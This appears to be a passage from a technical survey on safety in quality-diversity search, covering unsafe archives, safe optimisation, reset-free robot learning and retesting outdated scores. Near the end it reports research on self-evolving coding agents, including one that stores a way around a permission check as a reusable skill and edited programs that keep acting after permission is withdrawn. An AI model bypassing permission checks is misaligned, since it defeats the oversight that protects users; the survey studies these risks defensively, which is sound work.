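| Plain MAP-Elites | −2.53 ± 0.19 | 3.01 ± 2.78 | 2.12 ± 0.02 | 25.6 ± 7.91 |
| Safe MAP-Elites | −2.20 ± 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.57 | 1.64 ± 0.01 | 1.10 ± 1.22 |
| Pareto Safe MAP-Elites | −2.27 ± 0.17 | 0.58 ± 0.52 | 1.65 ± 0.01 | 1.42 ± 1.62 |

The intervals for the two safe versions overlap on every measure, so using unsafe solutions as parents had no detectable effect. Both versions were far safer than plain MAP-Elites on the Acrobot. Much of that improvement probably came from the rules they share for storing policies and choosing which one to use.

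All this breeding happens inside the learned model, so a policy that enters the forbidden zone there does no damage, although a wrong prediction can still lead the machine into danger. The lineages are also short. The planner starts with 25 policies, breeds five at a time for 15 rounds until it has tried 100, and then discards the archive before the next time step. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about archives in which an unsafe ancestor can have descendants for thousands of generations.

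### The five-cell example with two archives

Suppose that the designer of the five-cell search stores falling gaits in an archive of their own. Until a gait falls, all parents come from cells 1 to 3. As before, the search takes about 29 evaluations to fill a new cell, which is almost always cell 4. From then on, the falling gait supplies half the parents, and the chance of reaching cell 5 is

(1/2) · 0.1 + (1/2) · (1/3) · 0.001 ≈ 0.0502

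per evaluation. The first run takes about 20 more evaluations, or 49 in total, and about nine children fall along the way. Without any safety rule, the search needed 69 evaluations and about 10 falls. With a hard filter, it needed 3,000 evaluations and 101 falls.

If the unsafe archive stays open after the first run, about 43 percent of children fall, because the falling gait still supplies half the parents and most of its children fall too. If the designer closes the archive, so that only cells 1, 2, 3 and 5 supply parents, the rate drops to

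(1/4) · (0.1 + 0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 5 percent.

The timing makes a large difference over 1,000 evaluations:

| Search | Average falls | Chance of having found a run |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | 196 | Over 99% |
| Hard filter | 36 | 28% |
| Separate archive, always open | 413 | Over 99% |
| Separate archive, closed after the first run | 57 | Over 99% |

Changing the share of unsafe parents affects the number of evaluations before the first run more than the number of falls. If the falling gait supplies a tenth of the parents, the first run takes about 126 evaluations and 12 falls. If it supplies nine tenths, the first run takes about 40 evaluations and nine falls. The lower share therefore slows the search but adds only about three falls, and it limits later falls if the archive is left open too long. With a tenth of parents unsafe, only about 13 percent of children fall after the first run.

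In a real search, the designer doesn't know which safe niches remain to be found, so can't be sure when to close the archive. One rule is to close it after a long stretch in which no unsafe parent has a child in an empty safe cell. In this example, a stretch of 100 evaluations would be enough, since the chance of failing to reach cell 5 in that time is 0.6 percent. If a crossing succeeds once in 10,000 evaluations, the stretch would have to be about 30,000 evaluations to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 percent.

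Closing the archive reduces later falls but does not change the ancestry of the stored gaits. About 99 percent of first runs have a parent that fell, and every later run descended from one of these has the same unsafe ancestor. A jump from cell 3 can still produce an independent run about once in 4,000 evaluations, but the new run is stored only if it outscores the one already in cell 5.

As in the search without a filter, unsafe ancestry can spread back to cell 3. While the unsafe archive is open, about one child in 20 is a brisk walk whose parent fell. To prevent this spread, the search can mark every child whose parent is unsafe or already marked, and stop marked gaits from replacing unmarked safe elites. Cells 1 to 3 then keep their safe ancestry, but the search sometimes rejects a better walk.

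### When unsafe ancestry matters

For many constraints, a solution's ancestry is irrelevant. A game map with clear paths between its bases is playable even if its parent had a wall across the middle, and the program can check every path exactly. Game levels are therefore well suited to two-population search.

Ancestry matters more when a solution can pass the test and still be dangerous. A child of an unsafe parent may inherit a flaw that the test doesn't cover. It may also be only barely safe, because selection moves the unsafe archive towards the edge of the safe region and many of the children that cross will land just inside. If the limit is a tilt of 30 degrees, a gait that reaches 29 passes, but a worn motor or a patch of gravel could tip the robot over.

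A search that breeds only from safe gaits can also produce thin safety margins, because the fastest gaits often lie near the safety limit. A designer worried about margins should measure them directly, for example by repeating each trial with small disturbances. Another option is to hold the children of unsafe parents to a stricter limit, such as 25 degrees, though this would also reject some useful crossings.

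The designer can also consider ancestry when releasing solutions. The interactive system in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* breeds from both archives but shows users only feasible layouts, so whether they see a layout depends on its own test result. For a robot, the designer could also require a further inspection of marked gaits before use. In the five-cell example, with marked gaits barred from cells 1 to 3, only the run in cell 5 would need this inspection.

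## What if merely trying a solution can do harm?

Penalties, hard filters and separate archives all act on a measured result, so they apply only after a solution has been tried. If a robot falls and breaks a leg during the trial, they act too late to prevent the damage.

Kim and colleagues call this kind of problem safe optimisation. The search maximises quality while a measured safety value must stay at or above a threshold h in every trial. A safety budget limits the number of irrecoverable losses, and the run ends when it is used up, even if ordinary trials remain. In experiments that sought electrical stimulation patterns for rats with spinal cord injuries, the budget was zero, because a bad pattern could set back an animal's recovery. For robots it can be the number of spare machines, as Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024) point out in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*. The experimenter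 usually supplies a few safe seeds to start from.

A safety budget changes the comparison between archive rules. Suppose that the designer of the five-cell search has ten robots and every fall destroys one. With a hard filter, a trial is 101 times as likely to produce a fall as a run, so the chance of finding a run before the tenth fall is

1 − (101/102)¹⁰ ≈ 9 percent.

The chance of finishing a run without losing all ten robots is about 62 percent with no safety rule and about 64 percent with a separate unsafe archive, because allowing falling gaits to breed reduces falls to eight or nine per run. The filter gives the cleanest archive but the lowest chance of finishing. Even with the separate archive, about a third of attempts lose all ten robots.

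### When each failure shrinks the population

*Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments* (Allmendinger and Knowles, 2011) studies how to set up an evolutionary search when testing a solution can destroy the hardware it runs on. The motivating example is a robotic capsule that a patient swallows. The engineers have a fixed number of prototypes and send new control software to each. If the software destroys a capsule, every later generation has one fewer for testing.

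The simulations used 30 prototypes, 50-bit genomes and up to 200 generations, with results averaged over 100 runs for each setting. The 30 best of 1,000 random solutions formed the first population, and any solution that scored below the 250th best was lethal. The test problems were artificial landscapes that varied in how many other bits influence each bit's effect and in how unequal the bits are in importance. Losses did the most damage when both were high. In that case, a search with a conventional setup lost all its prototypes after about 25 generations on average.

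The table gives the average best fitness on one of these hard landscapes. "Best of four" means that each parent is the fittest of four randomly drawn solutions.

| Parents | Mutation and crossover | Without lethal solutions | With lethal solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | One bit flipped | 0.7317 | 0.6918 |
| Best of four | One bit flipped | 0.7275 | 0.7072 |
| Best of four | Two bits flipped | 0.7294 | 0.6770 |
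| Best of four | Each bit flipped with probability 1/50 | 0.7272 | 0.6902 |
| Best of four | One bit flipped, crossover rate 0.5 | 0.7265 | 0.6936 |
| Only the single best | One bit flipped | 0.7207 | 0.7102 |
| Independent hill-climbers | One bit flipped | 0.7434 | 0.6651 |

Keeping mutations small mattered most. Flipping each bit with probability 1/50 changes one bit on average, but it did worse than always flipping exactly one. The algorithm never tests exact copies of a parent, and about 42 percent of the remaining children differ from their parent in two or more bits. These larger changes are more likely to produce a lethal solution.

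Strong selection also helped when failure was lethal. The best-of-four draw then beat the uniform draw, which had done better when failure had no penalty. The hill-climbers, each of which follows its own lineage, fell from the best method in the table to the worst when failure became lethal.

This is a concern for QD search because MAP-Elites resembles the methods that suffered most. It also draws parents uniformly and keeps many separate lineages. The comparison is loose, though, since none of the tested algorithms had an archive or a descriptor. The same number also measured both fitness and safety, so breeding from the best solutions meant breeding from those furthest from the lethal threshold. By contrast, a fast robot gait may be close to a fall, in which case favouring high scorers could wreck more robots.

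Two other findings carry over more easily. With a fixed total of 6,000 trials, testing many prototypes for a few generations worked better than testing a few prototypes for many generations. When Allmendinger and Knowles let a program learn when to change its settings, a policy that did well took more random steps only when the run was near its end and enough prototypes were left.

### Judging a candidate by its neighbours

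All the algorithms in that study kept lethal solutions out of the population, but none could judge a candidate before trying it. Violation avoidance makes a crude judgement from the nearest solution already tried. SafeOpt, a method from 2015, makes a more careful one. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and accepts a candidate x only if some solution xₛ that it already considers safe satisfies

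l(xₛ) − L · dist(xₛ, x) ≥ h

Here l(xₛ) is a cautious estimate of the safety value at xₛ, and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the safety value can change with distance. If a gait tilts 10 degrees less than the limit and tilt changes by at most 5 degrees per unit of distance, every gait within two units of it is safe.

If L and the estimates are right, the region that this rule accepts around a safe solution contains no unsafe ones. The search can use solutions in one region as stepping stones to the next, but it cannot cross an unsafe gap this way. If unsafe solutions completely separate a robot's safe walks from its safe runs, a search that starts from walks and follows this rule will never try a run.

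Kim and colleagues compared SafeOpt and three relatives with violation avoidance and with an evolutionary algorithm that ignored safety. They ran each setting 20 times, with 100 trials per run, on landscapes with two parameters, and recorded the best quality found and the number of unsafe trials. On a landscape with one hill and a safety budget of zero, SafeOpt and its relative Safe-UCB climbed efficiently. However, Kim and colleagues computed the Lipschitz constant L from the true function, an advantage that real experiments lack.

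The other landscape had four hills, and the safety threshold acted like a water level that turned some or all of them into islands. When the search began on a hill that was always an island, no method reached the highest hill. When it began with seeds on the two hills next to the highest, violation avoidance could reach the top even if all four hills were islands, by making unsafe trials on the way. With a safety budget of zero, it did very poorly because the first failure came early and ended the run. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB barely improved on their seeds. The landscape is steepest at its outer edges, so the value of L made them far too cautious on the gentler slopes where the search began.

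Violation avoidance ran only slightly fewer unsafe trials than the algorithm that ignored safety. Uchida and colleagues confirmed this weakness and proposed an alternative, safe CMA-ES, which estimates L during the run. When a candidate lies outside the estimated safe region, the algorithm repairs it before the trial by moving it to a nearby point inside. In tests of early progress with five parameters, more than 75 percent of runs had no unsafe trials. With 20 parameters, the first iterations produced some unsafe trials on two of the four functions, probably because the model had too little data. In longer tests the median number of unsafe trials was zero, but on one 20-parameter function safe CMA-ES needed almost twice as many trials as the other algorithms. All the test functions were synthetic.

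*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* applies the same idea to bit strings. If the estimate of L is too high, only solutions already tried count as safe, and the search stops. The algorithm therefore caps its estimate so that the neighbours of at least one safe solution always count as safe, even if they are actually unsafe.

### Reset-Free QD in simulation

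These methods look for one best solution. Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, brought prediction into QD search. A reset is the moment when a person carries the robot back to its starting point, which is impractical over thousands of trials. Their method, Reset-Free QD, works as follows:

1. Run some random behaviours and use the recorded movements to train a dynamics model, a group of neural networks that predict the robot's next state from its current state and action.
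2. Run a QD search inside the model. Mutate solutions, predict each child's performance and descriptor, and keep those that would earn a place in an imagined archive.
3. Put the new solutions in a buffer of candidates, and predict where each would take the robot from its present position.
4. Reject candidates that would end in a danger zone. Rank the rest, for example by novelty, and run the top one.
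5. Measure the result, apply the ordinary archive rules to it, and retrain the model.
6. If the robot has left the safe zone, stop exploring. From the behaviours already tried on the robot, run the one that should improve its safety most.

The method scores the safety of a state s by its distance from danger:

ε(s) = (distance from s to the danger zone − β) / (largest such distance so far − β)

where β is an extra margin. The simplest rule accepts a candidate if its predicted end state s′ has ε(s′) > 0. A stricter one requires ε(s′) > ε(s) · (1 − ε(s)). By this rule, a robot at 0.1, close to danger, must keep at least 90 percent of its present score, while a robot at 0.9 need keep only 10 percent.

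Whether a gait is safe here depends on where the robot stands. A gait that moves it half a metre forward is harmless in the middle of the zone but unsafe at the edge. Counting a gait's unsafe ancestors therefore makes little sense for this constraint, because the gait has no fixed safety label that its descendants could share. The count is suited to gaits that make the robot fall wherever it tries them.

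Lim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated six-legged robot that had to learn to walk in every direction while staying inside a circle of radius 2 metres. They compared it with a plain QD algorithm and with Dynamics-Aware QD, which also searches inside a model but has no safety selection. With both of these algorithms, the robot was reset whenever it strayed more than 50 cm outside the circle. Each run had 10,000 evaluations, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

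| Method | Resets | Steps outside the circle | Recovery steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QD | 54 | 908 | None available |
| Dynamics-Aware QD | 114 | 1,039.5 | None available |
| Reset-Free QD | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Reset-Free QD also filled slightly more of the behaviour space than Dynamics-Aware QD, so the safety selection did not reduce variety. Having a model did not by itself make the search safer, since Dynamics-Aware QD needed twice as many resets as plain QD, perhaps because it learned sooner to walk long distances.

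The two rules above, which use only the predicted distance from danger, were relatively unsafe. With rules that also required the robot to head away from danger, it needed far fewer recovery steps. In a room full of columns, there may be no direction that leads away from danger, so Lim and colleagues used the simplest rule there and ranked candidates by safety and by how closely the networks' predictions agreed. In a 4-by-4-metre room with up to 15 columns, this version performed as well as Dynamics-Aware QD with a reset after every collision. Without resets, Dynamics-Aware QD deteriorated quickly as they added columns.

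Lim and colleagues also tried breeding candidates in the model with a preference for those on which the networks disagreed, those on which the networks agreed, or those that moved in a random direction through behaviour space. Ordinary mutation, without these preferences, gave the best coverage and the fewest safety problems, however they ranked the candidates afterwards. They suggest that a varied buffer is more likely than one full of predictable behaviours to contain something suitable for the robot's present position, such as a behaviour that leads away from a wall.

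The safety test was narrow. The robot had a map of the danger zones, the rules covered only where a behaviour would end and not its path, and falling over did not count as unsafe.

### Two hours on a physical robot

In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023) moved the method to a 3D-printed robot with four legs and 12 joints. Each behaviour lasted five seconds and was described by 24 numbers. The robot explored inside a circle of radius 0.5 metres and had to use recovery behaviours to return if it left. A run lasted two hours, but ended early if the robot went more than 0.75 metres from the centre. Smith and colleagues ran four versions of the search, four times each.

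| Version | Dynamics model | Recovery | Evaluations, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset-Free QD | Yes | Yes | 600 |
| Without the model | No | Yes | 1,400 |
| Without recovery | Yes | No | About 100 |
| MAP-Elites | No | No | About 100 |

Without recovery, the robot walked out of bounds after about 100 evaluations, or little more than eight minutes of movement. The model helped only slightly. With recovery, the robot lasted long enough to build a varied archive, which it used in a later test to find its way through a maze.

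According to the abstract, both the model and recovery are necessary for the best archive, but the results support this only for recovery. The version without a model matched the full method in coverage and best fitness, and did slightly better in the maze. With the model, the full method needed fewer than half as many evaluations to get an archive of similar quality, which is useful if every evaluation risks damage. The model did not save time, because 600 five-second trials take only 50 minutes and much of the remaining run time went on training and prediction.

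Recovery works because a robot that walks out of the circle can walk back in, but it cannot undo a broken leg. Smith and colleagues handled part of this irreversible risk more simply, by limiting how far each joint could turn so that the legs could not hit the body and the robot was less likely to flip over. Such a limit excludes dangerous movements without predicting anything. The safety filter could not protect the first trials, because each run began with ten random behaviours to give the search a starting point. In one case, these took the robot out of bounds. Smith and colleagues do not report the number of falls or breakages.

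### Building the constraint into learning

Reset-Free QD learns behaviours first and screens them before each trial. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, instead build the constraint into the learning. Their method, URSA, trains one neural network to perform many skills. The network receives a description of the desired skill, such as how much each foot should touch the ground, and produces the movements. A repertoire of up to 4,096 descriptions replaces the archive.

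The user writes a cost function that is positive only in unsafe states. A second network, the cost critic, predicts the total future cost of each skill, and the constraint is that this total must not exceed zero. Training maximises

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) · V − λ₁(1 − λ₂) · (D − δ) − λ₂ · C

where V is the expected reward, D is the gap between the requested skill and the actual behaviour, δ is the gap allowed, and C is the predicted cost. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ lie between 0 and 1, and networks adjust them for each state and skill. When the predicted cost is too high, λ₂ rises. At λ₂ = 1, only safety counts. This is an adaptive penalty, but with a separate weight for every skill, which avoids the problem of finding one weight for a whole archive.

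The cost function determines how strict the constraint is. For forward walking, the cost was 0.7 minus a score for being upright. An upright robot therefore has a negative cost, which can cancel the positive cost of a fall. If the upright score runs from 0 to 1, a robot could lie flat for nearly 30 percent of the time and still satisfy the constraint. For a task with target speeds, the cost could never go below zero, so time spent upright could not offset time on the ground.

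URSA also has a hard filter, which never adds a description from an unsafe state to the repertoire. But URSA keeps its experience of unsafe states as training data for the networks that control every skill. So although URSA has no parents or offspring in the usual sense, falls can still shape later skills.

A real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, learned a set of forward gaits in five hours. Grillotti and colleagues then disabled joints or whole legs and gave the robot eight attempts to find a gait in its repertoire that still worked. It did better than the comparison method, which learns a single gait, in three of five damage cases, though with only two runs for each. A person had to bring the robot back whenever it left the training area. Grillotti and colleagues do not report how often that happened or how often the robot fell. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn varied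 gaits under a safety constraint, but not how much harm the constraint prevented.

Related work on robot arms is closer to a plain penalty. *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) rewards an arm for behaving in distinct ways and uses a safety critic to hold back that reward when a skill is risky. It aims to produce skills that a later program can combine without considering safety again. The tests were in simulation, where the critic can learn from violations without causing damage. *SLIM* (2024) gives each goal its own critic, which largely removes the need to tune the balance between safety and variety.

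### What prediction cannot do

A model learns from the robot's past trials, so it is most reliable for similar behaviours, but QD search looks for different ones. Step 4 of Reset-Free QD may rank candidates by novelty. In that case, of the candidates that passed the safety check, the robot runs the one least like anything it has done.

Disagreement between the networks gives some warning, because their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce. It is a reason to try a solution when the goal is exploration, but a reason to avoid one when the goal is to protect the robot. Lim and colleagues favoured disagreement in some settings and avoided it in others. For the rooms with columns they chose safety, and accepted that ranking by novelty might have given a slightly better archive. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. If a robot has never fallen, for example, all of them have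 been trained only on upright walking.

The usual protection is a wider margin, which also rejects safe candidates. In SafeOpt, doubling L halves how far a gait can be from a known safe one and still be accepted. This cuts the accepted area to a quarter when there are two parameters, and divides the accepted volume by 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, for the six-legged robot in the opening example, which has 36.

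Mathematical guarantees do not remove this difficulty. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the error bounds that make SafeOpt provably safe are often too wide to use, so programmers replace them with a fixed width, such as two standard deviations. This voids the guarantee and can lead to safety violations. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such methods are safe in practice while they depend on a bound for how irregular the unknown function is. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still describes the bounds as often conservative, but accepts that the shortcuts may produce usefully cautious behaviour.

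*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that violations occur mainly when the algorithm deliberately tests the edge of the known safe region to see whether the region can be expanded. A QD search that tries to fill every niche has to test that edge repeatedly. The paper recommends adding physical interlocks and emergency shutdowns.

The ten-robot example shows how much a predictor can help. Suppose the search uses a hard filter, and a model also screens each candidate before its trial. The model rejects some candidates that would fall and, by mistake, some that would run.

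| Falls rejected | Runs rejected | Chance of a run before the tenth fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9% |
| 90% | None | 61% |
| 90% | 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% |

A predictor that rejects runs as often as falls does not change the chance of finding a run before the robots break. If it rejects 90 percent of both, the robots last longer, but the search needs ten times as many candidates to find a run. This is likely if the model was trained only on walks, because runs and falls may be equally unlike its training data. With one robot instead of ten, the chance of success is only 9 percent, even with the model that rejects 90 percent of falls and no runs.

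### Unsafe ancestors that exist only in a model

A robot has to try a solution on hardware before that solution can be a tested parent, but a search inside a model can breed from a falling gait without any robot falling. Reset-Free QD applies its safety check only to solutions the robot runs, so its search in the model can also breed from solutions that would fail the check. Guided Safe Shooting also breeds solutions in a model.

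This offers a way around the trap that SafeOpt leaves a search in. If the model were accurate, the five-cell search could keep a separate unsafe archive inside the model, find a run after about 49 imagined evaluations and nine imagined falls, and have the robot try only that run. The robot would go from walking to running without falling, even though the run's parent fell in the model.

Imagined generations are hard to keep accurate because each one can move further from the behaviours the robot has actually performed. A designer can limit the number of imagined generations between physical trials, which keeps the search near its data but may stop it from reaching the far side of the gap. A physics simulator can predict a fall without data from earlier falls, but it has its own errors, and someone has to build it. The designer can also make falls less damaging, for example by hanging the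 robot from a loose harness, so that the model can learn from real falls without irrecoverable loss.

The program's lineage log should record whether each unsafe ancestor fell in a model or on the robot. Only falls on the robot count against the safety budget, but both kinds count as unsafe ancestry, since a running gait inherits the same parameters either way. A parent that fell only in a model is easier to lose track of, because if the program stores only solutions that the robot has tried, the running gait will appear in the archive with no record of the falling gait that produced it.

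## Does removing an unsafe solution later undo its influence?

A designer may not learn that a gait is unsafe until long after the archive has stored it, for example when the robot moves from a smooth floor to gravel or the designer lowers the tilt limit from 30 degrees to 25. By then the gait may have many descendants. The designer can delete only the gait, block its cell so that no similar gait replaces it, delete the gait and all its descendants, or retest the descendants and delete only those that fail.

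### An emptied cell fills up again

Suppose the designer of the five-cell search deletes the falling gait from cell 4 after a running gait has appeared in cell 5. The other four cells keep supplying parents, and about 5 percent of their children land in cell 4, so another falling gait fills it after about 20 evaluations. If the designer repeated the deletion every 100 evaluations, a falling gait would still occupy the cell about 80 percent of the time.

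Blocking the cell prevents unsafe solutions in it from influencing the search. In a wholly unsafe niche, this loses only the solutions the search might have reached through it. In a mixed niche, a complete block also excludes safe gaits, so the block should apply only to unsafe ones, as a hard filter for that cell.

Deleting an unsafe elite does not bring back the safe gaits it kept out of a mixed niche, and neither does raising the penalty. If the program kept the genomes of rejected solutions, it can put the best safe one in the empty cell. Otherwise, the search has to find a safe gait again.

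In novelty search, deleting falling gaits from the archive makes falling count as novel again, so the search may repeat earlier falls. The risk may be small, though. In the six mazes that Gomes and colleagues used, novelty search with no archive succeeded about as often as the best versions with one, when it measured novelty against only the five nearest neighbours.

### How far a branch spreads

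Suppose that an archive grows from 100 elites to 1,000, that each new elite is the child of a uniformly chosen one, and that no elite is ever replaced. One of the first 100 is unsafe. Call this elite and all its descendants its branch. If the branch holds b of the n stored elites, the next arrival joins it with probability b/n, so its expected size becomes

b + b/n = b · (n + 1)/n

On average, a branch grows in proportion to the archive, so one that starts as 1 elite in 100 has 10 when the archive reaches 1,000. Deleting the original elite then leaves about nine descendants, which may or may not be unsafe. On average, only 2.3 of them are its own children, so a program that also deletes the children still leaves most of the branch in place.

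The number of descendants varies widely around the average. About 10 percent of such elites have none, half have six or fewer, and about 4 percent have 30 or more.

Deleting the elite earlier helps, but the benefit shrinks quickly:

| Archive size at deletion | Descendants at that point, on average | Descendants once the archive reaches 1,000, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 |
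| 500 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9 |

By the time the archive has doubled, the unsafe elite has on average one child or grandchild, whose offspring eventually make up most of the elite's branch.

Crossover gives an unsafe solution many more descendants. If every new elite has two uniformly chosen parents, roughly 90 of the 1,000 elites will descend from the unsafe solution. Deleting all of them would remove many solutions that inherited very little from it.

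Real archives also replace elites, so some branches die out while others take over cells from unrelated lineages. And some systems do not draw parents uniformly. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of coding agents, programs in which a language model writes software, and has them rewrite their own code. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), it chooses a parent with score s and c children with probability proportional to

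σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. An unsafe agent that scores 0.8 is about 3.5 times as likely to be chosen as an agent that scores 0.4, if neither has children. After three children its chance falls below that of the childless agent. But if its children also score 0.8, each of them starts with the full weight, so the branch can keep growing even when the original has almost stopped breeding.

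### Deleting the branch or retesting it

Whether to delete the whole branch depends on how often the fault passes from parent to child. Suppose a child of an unsafe parent is unsafe with probability r, and children of safe parents are always safe. When the archive has grown tenfold, the branch contains about 10ʳ unsafe elites, counting the original.

| Chance that an unsafe parent's child is unsafe | Unsafe elites left after deleting only the original | Safe elites lost by deleting the whole branch |
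|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 9 | 0 |

Retesting avoids both losses if the test is right. It takes about nine trials for an average branch, which is easy in simulation. On a physical robot, each retest risks a fall, so a designer with few robots might prefer to delete the branch without testing it.

Both rules need an accurate record of which solutions descend from which. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends quarantining an unsafe component and recording its lineage before deleting it, since deletion can destroy the evidence of where it spread. It adds that any claim of recovery covers only the known descendants. In a QD archive, quarantine would mean moving the unsafe elite to a separate store and never breeding from it or releasing it.

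Without records of ancestry, comparing solutions is an unreliable way to find an unsafe solution's descendants. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tries to identify which agent, and which version of it, first introduced an unsafe behaviour into another agent's code. A search for similar faults would miss some descendants, because rewriting can hide their resemblance to the ancestor, and would include some unrelated solutions, because two agents can develop the same fault independently.

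An unsafe solution can also affect more than its descendants. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that stores a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. If developers later train a model on the agent's work, the model may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the skill will not remove the shortcut from the model.

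In CMA-ME, an unsafe elite that helped shape a local search's learned pattern of mutation continues to affect that search after the elite is deleted, until the search restarts. Lasting influence can also be useful. A dynamics model trained on falls predicts later falls better, so the designer should keep those records.

### Scores that go out of date

MAP-Elites normally tests a solution once and then relies on the stored result. If conditions change, both the score and the descriptor can be wrong. Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2024), in *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search*, measured how quickly an archive decays in this way. They counted an elite as surviving if it would still earn a place after the entire archive was retested. Their two tasks were a mathematical function whose best point kept moving and a simulated spacecraft landing in changing wind.

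| Retesting rule | Survival, moving function | Survival, spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 59% |
| Part of the archive | 80–87% | 63–76% |
| The whole archive, after a detected change | 99% | 99% |

These figures are for MAP-Elites. All the partial rules retest elites that a newcomer might replace. Some also regularly retest a sample of the oldest elites to detect changes, and these rules worked better. On the moving function, the partial rule that used the fewest evaluations brought survival back above 75 percent about as reliably as full retesting, with 12 percent as many evaluations.

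Partial retesting is less attractive for safety. If the program retests only challenged elites, an unsafe elite in a rarely visited niche can keep its old result for a long time. Sampling the oldest elites will probably reach it sooner, but it may still breed or be used before then. In the spacecraft task, retesting only challenged elites was not significantly better than no retesting. Gallotta and colleagues suggest that most new solutions landed in empty cells, where there was no elite to retest. Neither task had a safety constraint, so the survival figures do not measure how many of the outdated elites would have been dangerous.

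A retested elite may also turn out to belong in another cell, where it has to compete with the occupant. The occupant also needs a retest and may move in turn, so one retest can set off a chain of others.

### When stored scores protect unsafe programs

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on outdated safety results. In the study, language models repeatedly edited small programs that must get permission before each protected action. The models tried to reduce the overhead of these checks without weakening them. A common edit was to store a permission and reuse it until its version number changed.

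After eight rounds of editing, the researchers changed what permission depended on. In one version of the task, someone further up a chain of delegation could now withdraw permission without changing the local version number. A program that relied on that number would keep acting after its permission was withdrawn. The original program remained correct because it checked permission on every request.

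The study covered 48 histories, each a separate run of editing. Half used OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary coding system, and half used functions taken from the DGM. Every program selected before the change had passed all the tests then in use. When the search kept ranking programs by their stored scores, it still selected unsafe programs in 22 of the 48 after 60 edits. Every affected archive already contained a correct alternative.

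In one DGM history, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero under the new rules. Correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits were already in the archive, but the system kept selecting the earlier program through edit 100.

Refreshing the scores reduced the number of histories with an unsafe selection from 22 to 0, although separate tests still found three unsafe programs. In the DGM history above, the refresh replaced the faulty program with the one from the thirteenth edit, before the editor wrote any new code. Once the unsafe programs had accurate scores, they no longer ranked first, even though Zhang and colleagues deleted nothing from the archives.

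That remedy works when a system chooses one program by rank. It would do less in plain MAP-Elites, where an unsafe elite with a score of zero can still hold a cell and be selected as a parent. The algorithm also has to remove an elite that fails a retest, or at least stop it from breeding.

### Retesting parents and retesting what runs

In a second study, Zhang and colleagues separated parent eligibility (whether the editor could revise a program) from release eligibility (whether the system could put it to use). They used 72 histories with three language models as editors and changed the rules after the fourth generation. For the next six generations, they varied whether a program had to pass the new tests to be eligible as a parent and whether it had to pass them to be eligible for release. This gave 432 parent selections and 432 release selections under each rule.

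| Retest parents | Retest deployed programs | Unsafe parents, of 432 | Unsafe deployed programs, of 432 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 47 | 132 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 132 |
| No | Yes | 46 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Retesting only the parents did not change the number of unsafe programs in use. The editor worked from safe code, but the system still used old test results to choose which programs to run. In 123 of the 132 unsafe selections, a new program that passed the current tests was already available.

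Retesting only the deployed programs removed every unsafe one from use, but the editor still revised unsafe parents in 46 cases. This protects users but leaves unsafe ancestry in later generations, so a designer who cares about lineages has to retest the parents too. The deployment retests raised the average number of tests per history from 439 to about 541, a fairly small increase.

An archive with outdated results was worse than no archive. Without an archive, the editor revised the current program, and the system tested that program and its replacements under the new rules. No unsafe program ran after the rules changed. An archive keeps old solutions, including their faults, unless something prompts a retest.

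### When every replacement fails

Detecting a fault doesn't remove the faulty program if the search has no acceptable replacement. Many systems follow what Zhang and colleagues call the keep rule. At each generation, the system tests the current program and its newly edited replacements:

- If at least one passes, the best of those that pass becomes the current program.
- If none passes, the current program stays in use, even though it has just failed.

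The rule makes sense for ordinary performance because it prevents a bad batch of edits from doing damage, but it can keep a known safety fault in use indefinitely.

One test isolated the keep rule's effect by giving two editors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two attempts to repair each of 42 failed programs. Both attempts failed for six of GPT's programs and eight of Sonnet's. The keep rule left all 14 unsafe programs running, while a rule that restored the original program made all 14 cases safe.

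In a longer follow-up with 198 histories, an unsafe program was still in use at 346 points after full testing began. Each time, it and both its replacements had failed, and the keep rule had retained the same code. All but one of the 346 points came from histories edited by Qwen3 Coder, a weaker editor, and many came from the same few starting programs, so the count is weak evidence of how often other systems would get stuck.

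Plain MAP-Elites keeps each cell's occupant until a better child arrives. Suppose a gait in cell 3 fails a retest on gravel, and all its children fail too. The gait stays in its cell, and the search keeps breeding from it, unless a separate rule removes it.

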